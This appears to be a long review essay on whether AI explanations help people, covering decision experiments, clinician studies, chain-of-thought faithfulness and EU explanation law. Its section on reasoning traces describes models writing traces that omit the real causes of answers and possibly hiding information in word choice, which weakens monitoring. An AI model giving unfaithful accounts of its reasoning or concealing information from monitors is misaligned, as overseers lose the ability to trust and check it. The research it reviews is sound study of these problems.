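| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With language-model explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

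People who saw the language model's explanations accepted more correct advice and corrected more errors, as explanations are supposed to help them do. They were the only group to do better than the AI, possibly because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. The flaws in the model's bad arguments may also have been easier to spot than those in the expert explanations, which came from Bansal and colleagues, who had deliberately written a case for each wrong answer. Still, people who saw the model's explanations left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

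People may also read an AI's explanation instead of checking its evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and they found these the most useful thing on the screen. But those who also got a written explanation used the documents less often, though they did turn to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. The more people trusted the AI, the more they tended to rely on its explanations rather than the documents. Reading an explanation is quicker than reading the sources, but it isn't an independent check, because the AI wrote the explanation.

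### Catching an error without understanding the model

Checking an AI's answer can protect people from errors without helping them understand the AI. A highlighted route shows that a maze has a way out, whether the AI found the exit that way or by some other method. Fok and Weld accept this and argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether people can verify the answer. They add that faithful explanations may still help people learn over time what an AI is good at. The successes with mazes and factual questions therefore suggest that explanations can help people make decisions, but they are weak evidence that people understand opaque models.

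Many important decisions also depend on predictions that an explanation can't verify, such as whether a borrower will default or a released prisoner will be arrested again. For such cases, Fok and Weld question whether researchers should count every acceptance of wrong AI advice as overreliance. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI gives both the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although a loan officer could not have told them apart.

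They would rather judge the officer's strategy, and call reliance appropriate if people follow the AI whenever it is more likely than they are to be right. Someone who would be right 60% of the time alone can then reasonably follow an AI that is right 70% of the time, unless something about the case suggests the AI is wrong. This is fairer to the officer, but it requires people to know how their own accuracy compares with the AI's, and many have no way to find out.

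### Learning from outcomes

People can find out whether the AI was right if they are told the correct answer after each decision. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that experiments had underrated human–AI teams by leaving out this feedback. They reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answers.

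Berger and colleagues also used a standardized gain, but they compared the team with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback, the team did worse (−0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). In studies with both, the gain was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the team may have done better or worse than its stronger member. Teams given both very probably did better than teams given only explanations. In studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

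Feedback and explanations could plausibly work well together, because an explanation can draw attention to a feature of the case and feedback can show whether the AI tends to be wrong when it relies on that feature. But none of the 74 studies varied the feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may also have had easier tasks or differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every question, and explanations still did no better than confidence scores. Feedback is also hard to provide in practice. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

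### Wrong explanations for right answers

An explanation can do harm even when the AI's advice is correct, if people learn from it. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After a short test, they classified 12 buildings with one of four kinds of support, and then six more without any. The AI's advice was always right, but some of its explanations were wrong. These mentioned features visible in the picture but attributed them to the wrong style.

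| Support | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had support, people given wrong explanations did significantly worse than people given correct explanations. Some of those given wrong explanations must have rejected correct advice, perhaps because the explanation didn't fit it. Afterwards, they also described the three styles significantly less well than people who had received advice without explanations.

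Spitzer and colleagues also report in their abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but the data are only suggestive. The gap between 63.3% and 72.5% could be chance (p = 0.085), and people with wrong explanations did about as well alone as people who had received only advice, and better than people who had received no support. The final test had just six buildings, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it came straight after the practice, so it can't show how long any harm would last.

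The descriptions are more worrying than the test scores because people can answer correctly for the wrong reasons, like the loan officer who thought the rent model used income. An officer who learned from plausible but wrong explanations could approve and refuse the right people for months while giving applicants false reasons.

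## Studies with doctors using explained AI

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public working on unfamiliar tasks. Doctors should be better able to use explanations to check a model's output. For example, if a model diagnoses pneumonia but its heatmap highlights the patient's bones, a radiologist knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs and can discount the diagnosis.

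### What doctors like and what helps them

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for scans, X-rays and other medical images. Attributions, mostly heatmaps, appeared in 37 of them. The review counts how many studies tested each outcome directly, and how many of those found a benefit:

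| Outcome | Studies that tested it | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Resistance to wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 |

The figure for diagnostic decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because some studies compared doctors who had AI advice and explanations with doctors who had neither. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a similar problem outside imaging. Its 121 participants caught 10% of infections with a standard clinical rule and about 60% with AI support, but the results were almost the same whether that support included feature contributions, similar cases or just statistics about the model's performance.

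The figures for understanding rely heavily on doctors' own ratings. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on what six types of AI output meant, the doctors often understood less than they thought. In another of the better-conducted studies, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

Ud Din and colleagues found more consistent benefits from example-based and concept-based explanations. Concept-based explanations describe a prediction in terms doctors use, such as anatomical landmarks. They suggest that comparing cases makes doctors think harder than looking at a highlighted region does. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. In the largest example-based study, 118 people preferred counterfactual images to heatmaps, but they were not medical experts. The two studies that found better resistance to wrong advice had 16 and 10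 participants. In the largest concept-based study, 46 clinicians judged the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases, but this result is only their opinion.

### Neurosurgeons and heatmaps

In 2024, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from that of advice in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans each. The surgeons worked alone, then with the prediction of an AI that was 88.0% accurate, and then with a heatmap as well. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which the researchers picked from 16 methods for its faithfulness to the model.

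The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added. That last step amounts to about seven more correct answers in 875 readings and could easily be chance. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes prompted by the explanations were wrong. (They nevertheless count this trial among the 23 studies in which explanations improved decisions, citing the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5%.)

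A faithful heatmap may have helped so little because neurosurgeons can already see where the tumour is. They need to know which of its features suggest a particular grade, and a heatmap over the tumour looks equally sensible whether the grade is right or wrong. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, add that a doctor who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted area will assume that the AI relied on it. Medical knowledge could make this unsupported assumption more likely, since experts can think of more reasons why an area might matter.

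### Deliberately biased models

A heatmap should be more useful if it highlights something a doctor knows is irrelevant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial, published in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the X-rays and records of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

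The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the models added or took away:

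| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and that recovery could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat but did not undo the harm.

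This result is discouraging because the conditions were favourable. The misleading cue was visible, the heatmap highlighted it, and the clinicians knew enough to see that it was irrelevant. Adebayo and colleagues had concluded that attributions can confirm reliance on a visible cue if the user already suspects it. But these clinicians were diagnosing a patient, not looking for faults in a model. Jabbour points out that they had to understand both what heatmaps show in general and what a particular one meant.

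Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, got similar results from 31 medical geneticists, who diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, seeing its prediction lowered the geneticists' accuracy by about 21 percentage points without heatmaps and 20 with them. The heatmaps did seem to affect confidence. It fell more after a wrong prediction, and rose more after a right one, among those who saw them. In a clinic, the extra doubt might lead a doctor to order another test, but the groups had only 18 and 13 people, so the difference may not be real. (Ud Din and colleagues list this study among those with favourable views of heatmaps, whereas Sümer and colleagues report that the geneticists liked the predictions and were sceptical of the explanations.)

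Two other experiments that Ud Din and colleagues discuss fit this pattern. In the larger one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not make them less likely to accept wrong suggestions, though people had designed these heatmaps by hand. In the other one, eye tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

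### Two studies of melanoma

Dermatologists recognise melanoma by characteristics with agreed names, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines, so an AI can explain a diagnosis in the same terms. Chanda and colleagues trained a network to do this and tested it with 116 clinicians. A year later, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tested an improved version with 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 2025). In both studies, participants first diagnosed pictures of melanomas and harmless moles with only the AI's diagnosis to help them. They then diagnosed the same pictures again, with the AI also naming the characteristics it had detected and marking them on the picture.

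| | First study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with AI diagnosis only | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy with explanations as well | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Participants who improved with explanations | 52 | 34 |
| Participants who got worse | 34 | 20 |
| Participants who stayed the same | 30 | 22 |
| Accuracy of the AI in testing | 81% | 86.5% |

(Accuracy here is the average of two shares, melanomas correctly identified and moles correctly identified.)

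In the first study, the 0.9-point gain could easily be chance, but the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with 67.9% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, up from 63%, although that increase could be chance too. In the later study, the 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, but it means that each dermatologist got, on average, less than half a picture more right out of 16.

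Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Participants in the first study also had to rate their confidence and trust, which may have distracted them. The AI in the later study was more accurate, and it gave only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the AI in the first study gave every characteristic it had detected. Neither study tested these factors separately.

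The two results may not conflict. Based on ranges calculated from the reported p-values, the first study is consistent with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of almost 3, and the later one with a gain of about 0.6 to 5 points. A true gain of 1 or 2 points would fit both.

Some of the later gain may also have come from dermatologists deferring more to the AI. Among the 753 diagnoses with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with the AI 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them, so agreement rose by 1.9 percentage points. If the AI was right on 86.5% of these pictures, accepting that much more advice indiscriminately would add (2 × 0.865 − 1) × 1.9, or about 1.4 points, which is half the gain. Dermatologists also always saw the pictures without explanations first, and nobody saw them twice without explanations. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors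 remember few of the medical images they have seen, but practice or closer attention could still have helped.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the first study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely did so became less accurate. The later study measured experience in years and found no relationship between experience and the gain from explanations.

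The two versions' explanations also differ in what they reveal about the AI. The first version diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma characteristics, so the characteristics it listed were its actual reasons, not a post-hoc account. The later version produces its diagnosis through a separate output, which the researchers trained partly on pictures without labelled characteristics. This made the diagnoses more accurate, but the AI can list characteristics that did not determine its diagnosis. The larger gain therefore came from the later version's explanations, which are weaker evidence of how the model works.

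### Written explanations for radiologists

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from a study of written ones. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to each diagnose 20 published cases, using a short description and one or two scans per case. One group worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

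| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. For the list, they refer to its first choice.)

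Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved on working without AI. It also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, which fits the data when reasoning is compared with the list of five. They suggest that a list can seem complete even when the right answer is missing, so doctors stop looking for alternatives.

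There is little sign, though, that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch more errors than the diagnosis alone did. They accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of those that came with little or no explanation. They accepted slightly more of the correct diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate, and one extra correct diagnosis in 20 cases could account for several of the 7.2 points.

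Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this second comparison leaves out the cases where AI support could make the most difference. With fewer cases, it could also miss a real benefit.

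GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so anything that persuaded them to accept more of its advice was likely to improve their scores, as in the early studies that Bansal and colleagues criticized. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore a promising way to present advice, but this doesn't show that the radiologists understood GPT-4.

### From vignettes to hospitals

Nearly all of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written cases or single images judged without meeting a patient. The descriptions in the radiology experiment averaged 55 words, and dermatologists in the melanoma studies had no information about the patient. Half of the pictures in the later melanoma study showed melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are clearly benign. A doctor could score higher on such a test by catching more melanomas or by raising fewer false alarms, and these have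 very different consequences when almost every patient is healthy.

Many of the studies are also very small. In the imaging review, 33 of the 51 had 10 participants or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias, partly for this reason. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when radiologists saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. The study used 912 images but only three radiologists, who looked at each scan without the heatmap first. More images would give a better estimate of how those three perform, but not of how much other radiologists would benefit.

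Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies of explained AI in real or nearly real clinical use, and the studies' results differ. In one emergency department, 45 physicians received an AI's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19 along with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. At three other centres, doctors graded narrowed neck arteries significantly better when they worked with an explained AI. The two systems differed in purpose, users and explanations, so it is hard to say which difference led to the different results.

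None of the 51 studies examined how doctors' use of explanations changes over time. With practice, doctors might learn which heatmaps to distrust, or they might stop looking at heatmaps altogether. Research on patients' outcomes is also missing, so even the studies that found better diagnoses can't show that anyone received better treatment.

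## Explanations written by language models

GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists more than a bare diagnosis did, but that doesn't show whether GPT-4 reached its diagnoses by the steps it wrote down. Language models can write a fluent explanation of almost any decision, including decisions they had no part in. Four kinds of text are common, and they can look much alike on a screen:

| Text | What the writer works from | What it must match to be faithful |
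|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The question, before there is an answer | The computation that leads to the answer |
| Summary of a trace | The finished trace | The trace, and through it the computation |
| Rationale | The question and the finished answer | The computation that has already happened |
| Narrated scores | Another method's output, such as SHAP values | The scores, and through them the model |

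A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, can help to produce the answer, because the model reads its own trace as it continues writing. The model writes a rationale after the answer, so the rationale cannot help to produce it. Suppose a bank has a language model decide on loan applications, and the model refuses an applicant. When the bank asks why, the model writes, "Your debt is high for your income." Almost anyone who saw the refusal and the applicant's debt and income would write the same thing, so the sentence is weak evidence of how the model decided.

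### Whether reasoning traces are faithful

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful. In the first, the model settles on an answer straight from the question and then writes steps that lead to it. To test for this, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer but the trace never mentions the hint, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which language models' traces often left out such causes.

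Writing a trace can also give the model room for computation it needs, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers look for this by altering parts of the trace and checking whether the model's performance drops as it should. A model could also hide information in its choice or order of words. If its accuracy drops when someone rewords the trace without changing the apparent meaning, the model was relying partly on the exact wording. No single test detects all three problems.

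The leading laboratories publish some results, but none reports a full set of tests. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its evaluations, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that traces from GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, are less faithful in some situations than those from an earlier model. Google DeepMind describes the traces of its Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative, but its safety reports don't systematically cover faithfulness.

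GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing a trace. This is worrying because 2025 research that Du and colleagues cite suggests that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer, which gives less reason to believe a trace when the model could have managed without it.

Many users see only a summary of the trace, which adds another step where information can get lost. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders the raw traces, because nobody can check a developer's faithfulness results without them.

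### Which steps made a difference

Even someone with the full trace may not be able to tell which parts of it mattered. Du and colleagues measured this by cutting a trace off just before a step, having the model finish it 50 times and counting how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

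Here *s* is everything written so far and *a* is the step. *V* is the chance, before the step, of reaching the original answer, and *Q* is that chance after the step.

In a trace for one geometry problem, the model writes that it may have made an error in setting up the problem and that it will check. Later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look equally important, but the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

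When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps in a reasoning trace from its text, the more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. Training a model for this task helped considerably with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right answer. The traces came from small models working on maths problems, and the study did not test people, so human readers might do better or worse.

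A step with a low advantage may still be necessary, and the trace may still be faithful. If the model would write an equivalent step in nearly every continuation, the original step has an advantage close to zero, even if the model could never solve the problem without a step of that kind. The measure identifies which steps changed the model's course, which readers can only partly see from the text.

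### Predicting a model from its own explanations

An explanation that isn't entirely faithful might still help people predict the model. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, describe a discouraging 2023 result. People found language models' explanations of their own answers very convincing, but how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they let people predict the models.

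Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They had a model answer a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model then used both to predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations carried useful information about every model in the study. They also seemed to draw on knowledge that an outside observer of the model would not have. But the predictor was itself a model, so the study doesn't show whether people can use this information.

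In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. If the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, for instance, the follow-up might ask about a sports car. People predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

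| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

People became much more confident but barely more accurate. According to the abstract, explanations consistently improved people's predictions, but accuracy rose for five of the seven types of follow-up question, stayed the same for one and fell for one. As in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, some of the extra confidence may have come from looking a second time.

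One participant's notes show how an explanation can mislead. GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and the participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of people abandoning a correct prediction because of a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't determine the model's answer.

Language models gained far more from the same kinds of explanation. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The fact that an explanation helps a model is therefore poor evidence that it would help a person. Rationales written after the answer helped the models as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it, so an explanation doesn't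 have to precede the answer to be useful for prediction.

### Explanations and false trust

People more often use these texts to decide whether to believe an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this use with high-school graduates and problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces are available.

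There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. False trust is the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
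|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The share of correct judgements comes from the paper's appendix, which fits the acceptance rates. The main results differ slightly and put traces and two-sided arguments level at 60.4%.)

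The abstract describes traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", and two-sided arguments as the only condition that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The data don't support this for traces. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 points with traces, the same as with two-sided arguments, and 6 points with only the answer. The answer-only group also had the highest false trust, so it is misleading to say that the explanations created it.

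One-sided arguments fit the abstract's description better. People who saw them accepted more correct answers, but also accepted more wrong answers than any other group. People who saw two-sided arguments had the lowest false trust and accepted the fewest wrong answers.

With groups this small, many of these differences could be due to chance. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between problems, people made significantly more correct judgements with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than with one-sided arguments (p = 0.017). A simpler comparison leaves the first result less certain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 17. Two-sided arguments did not differ significantly from traces on accuracy or on acceptance of right or wrong answers.

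The participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments after receiving the finished answer and instructions to explain why it was correct. The arguments therefore didn't describe how R1 had reached that answer.

People also judged answers less accurately when they felt that the trace helped them understand. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they didn't, but their judgements were correct only 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7%. This doesn't prove that the feeling of being helped caused the mistakes. People may have called a trace helpful because it had convinced them, and traces that led to wrong answers may have been harder to follow.

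Two-sided arguments are a promising way to make people more careful, but DeepSeek V3 wrote these too. In the paper's example, R1 evaluates an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer lists possible mistakes, such as a sign error. This could prompt a reader to check the calculation, but it doesn't show how R1 evaluated the integral.

### Putting attribution scores into words

A chart of SHAP values can be hard to read, so developers increasingly ask language models to describe it. The resulting explanation is accurate only if both the scores and the description are correct. A fluent description could make the same mistake as the refused applicant, presenting the SHAP value for debt as the effect of clearing the debt.

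*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a study in which 128 people saw seven explanation charts, including SHAP, LIME and heatmaps, with and without a description by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the descriptions, people's agreement that they understood how the model being explained worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in its prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and people who rarely used such tools gained more.

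The experiment didn't test whether anyone understood the models better, and Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have created an illusion of understanding. The text explained how to read each chart, which could well have helped. But GPT-5.6 Sol also had instructions to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. When it described a heatmap for faulty circuit boards, it wrote that such heatmaps had helped inspectors catch 93% of defects instead of 82%. That is a good reason to trust the system more, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the system works.

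*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written descriptions of SHAP values improved performance on tasks about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. All 2,730 judgements came from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people, and the same two models had written the descriptions. In one task, they estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had a description. Descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the other tasks either, although some of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a useful gain.

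To find out whether the content mattered, Lukassen and colleagues gave some judges a placebo. It was a full description of a different week's forecast, unlike the empty explanations that Shymanski and colleagues used.

| | Correct | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Description of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Description of another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

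Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The increases are small, the placebo's increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and failing to find a difference between the two descriptions doesn't show that they had the same effect.

The descriptions did the clearest harm when the researchers gave the forecasting model false figures for past electricity use, too low in winter and too high in summer. The judges recognised only 15% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they had a description, compared with 30% when they had none. The descriptions were written to reflect the SHAP values for the false figures, and they made implausible inputs sound reasonable. An explanation can match both the scores and the model and still make a bad forecast harder for a language model to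 spot. Nobody has yet repeated this test with people, who might notice that the winter figures are too low for a household.

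## Legal duties to explain and explainers with an interest in the outcome

Some laws require organizations to explain automated decisions to the people affected. A company that has to give reasons can easily produce convincing ones, whether or not they match its model. Whether such reasons would satisfy the law depends on the law's wording and, in practice, on whether anyone can check them against the model.

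### The EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Where it allows such decisions, people can generally express their views, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

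Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions one only in a recital, which is part of the preamble and not legally binding. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the GDPR created no general right to an explanation and that the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide what it did require.

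The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But this information suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that the information was wrong, and feared that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give incorrect answers.

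The Court of Justice ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this duty just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of its system doesn't excuse the company from this duty. The explanation has to let people understand which of their data the company used. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

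A counterfactual gives some of this information. But if the invented bank operated in the EU, telling the refused applicant to earn £45,000 probably wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show that the bank also considered their debt. The bank would be safer saying that it considered income and debt, and that either earning £45,000 or clearing the debt would have led to approval.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation would break the rule, because it would not describe what the company "actually applied". But this could be hard to prove. CK had reason to be suspicious because the explanation didn't fit the refusal. If the agency had sent her a low score and attributed it to a factor its system did not use, she might never have noticed.

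An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a full year, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not make disclosing all of this a general requirement. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may therefore be able to check an explanation that the person who receives it can't.

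### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of these duties, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Article | Duty | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
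|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers must make the system transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Organizations using the system must explain certain decisions to the people affected | From 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

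The starting date for Article 86 is not entirely certain. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated text of the Act's timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists no exception for Article 86. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when those rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant might therefore formally have the right to an explanation even though that right doesn't yet cover the bank's model.

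*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions, it can cover decisions that a person makes using an AI's output. A bank might be able to comply without explaining its model, by saying that the model gave the application a score of 30 and that a loan officer then refused it because of low income and high debt. If the officer had simply followed the score, those reasons would be plausible but would not describe how the officer reached the decision. Article 86 doesn't explicitly require the explanation to be correct, though courts could well decide that a false explanation is not "meaningful".

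The other two articles are about the organizations and staff that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a system without explanations might still comply. Instructions that present a system's heatmaps as the model's reasons would be incorrect unless the heatmaps were faithful.

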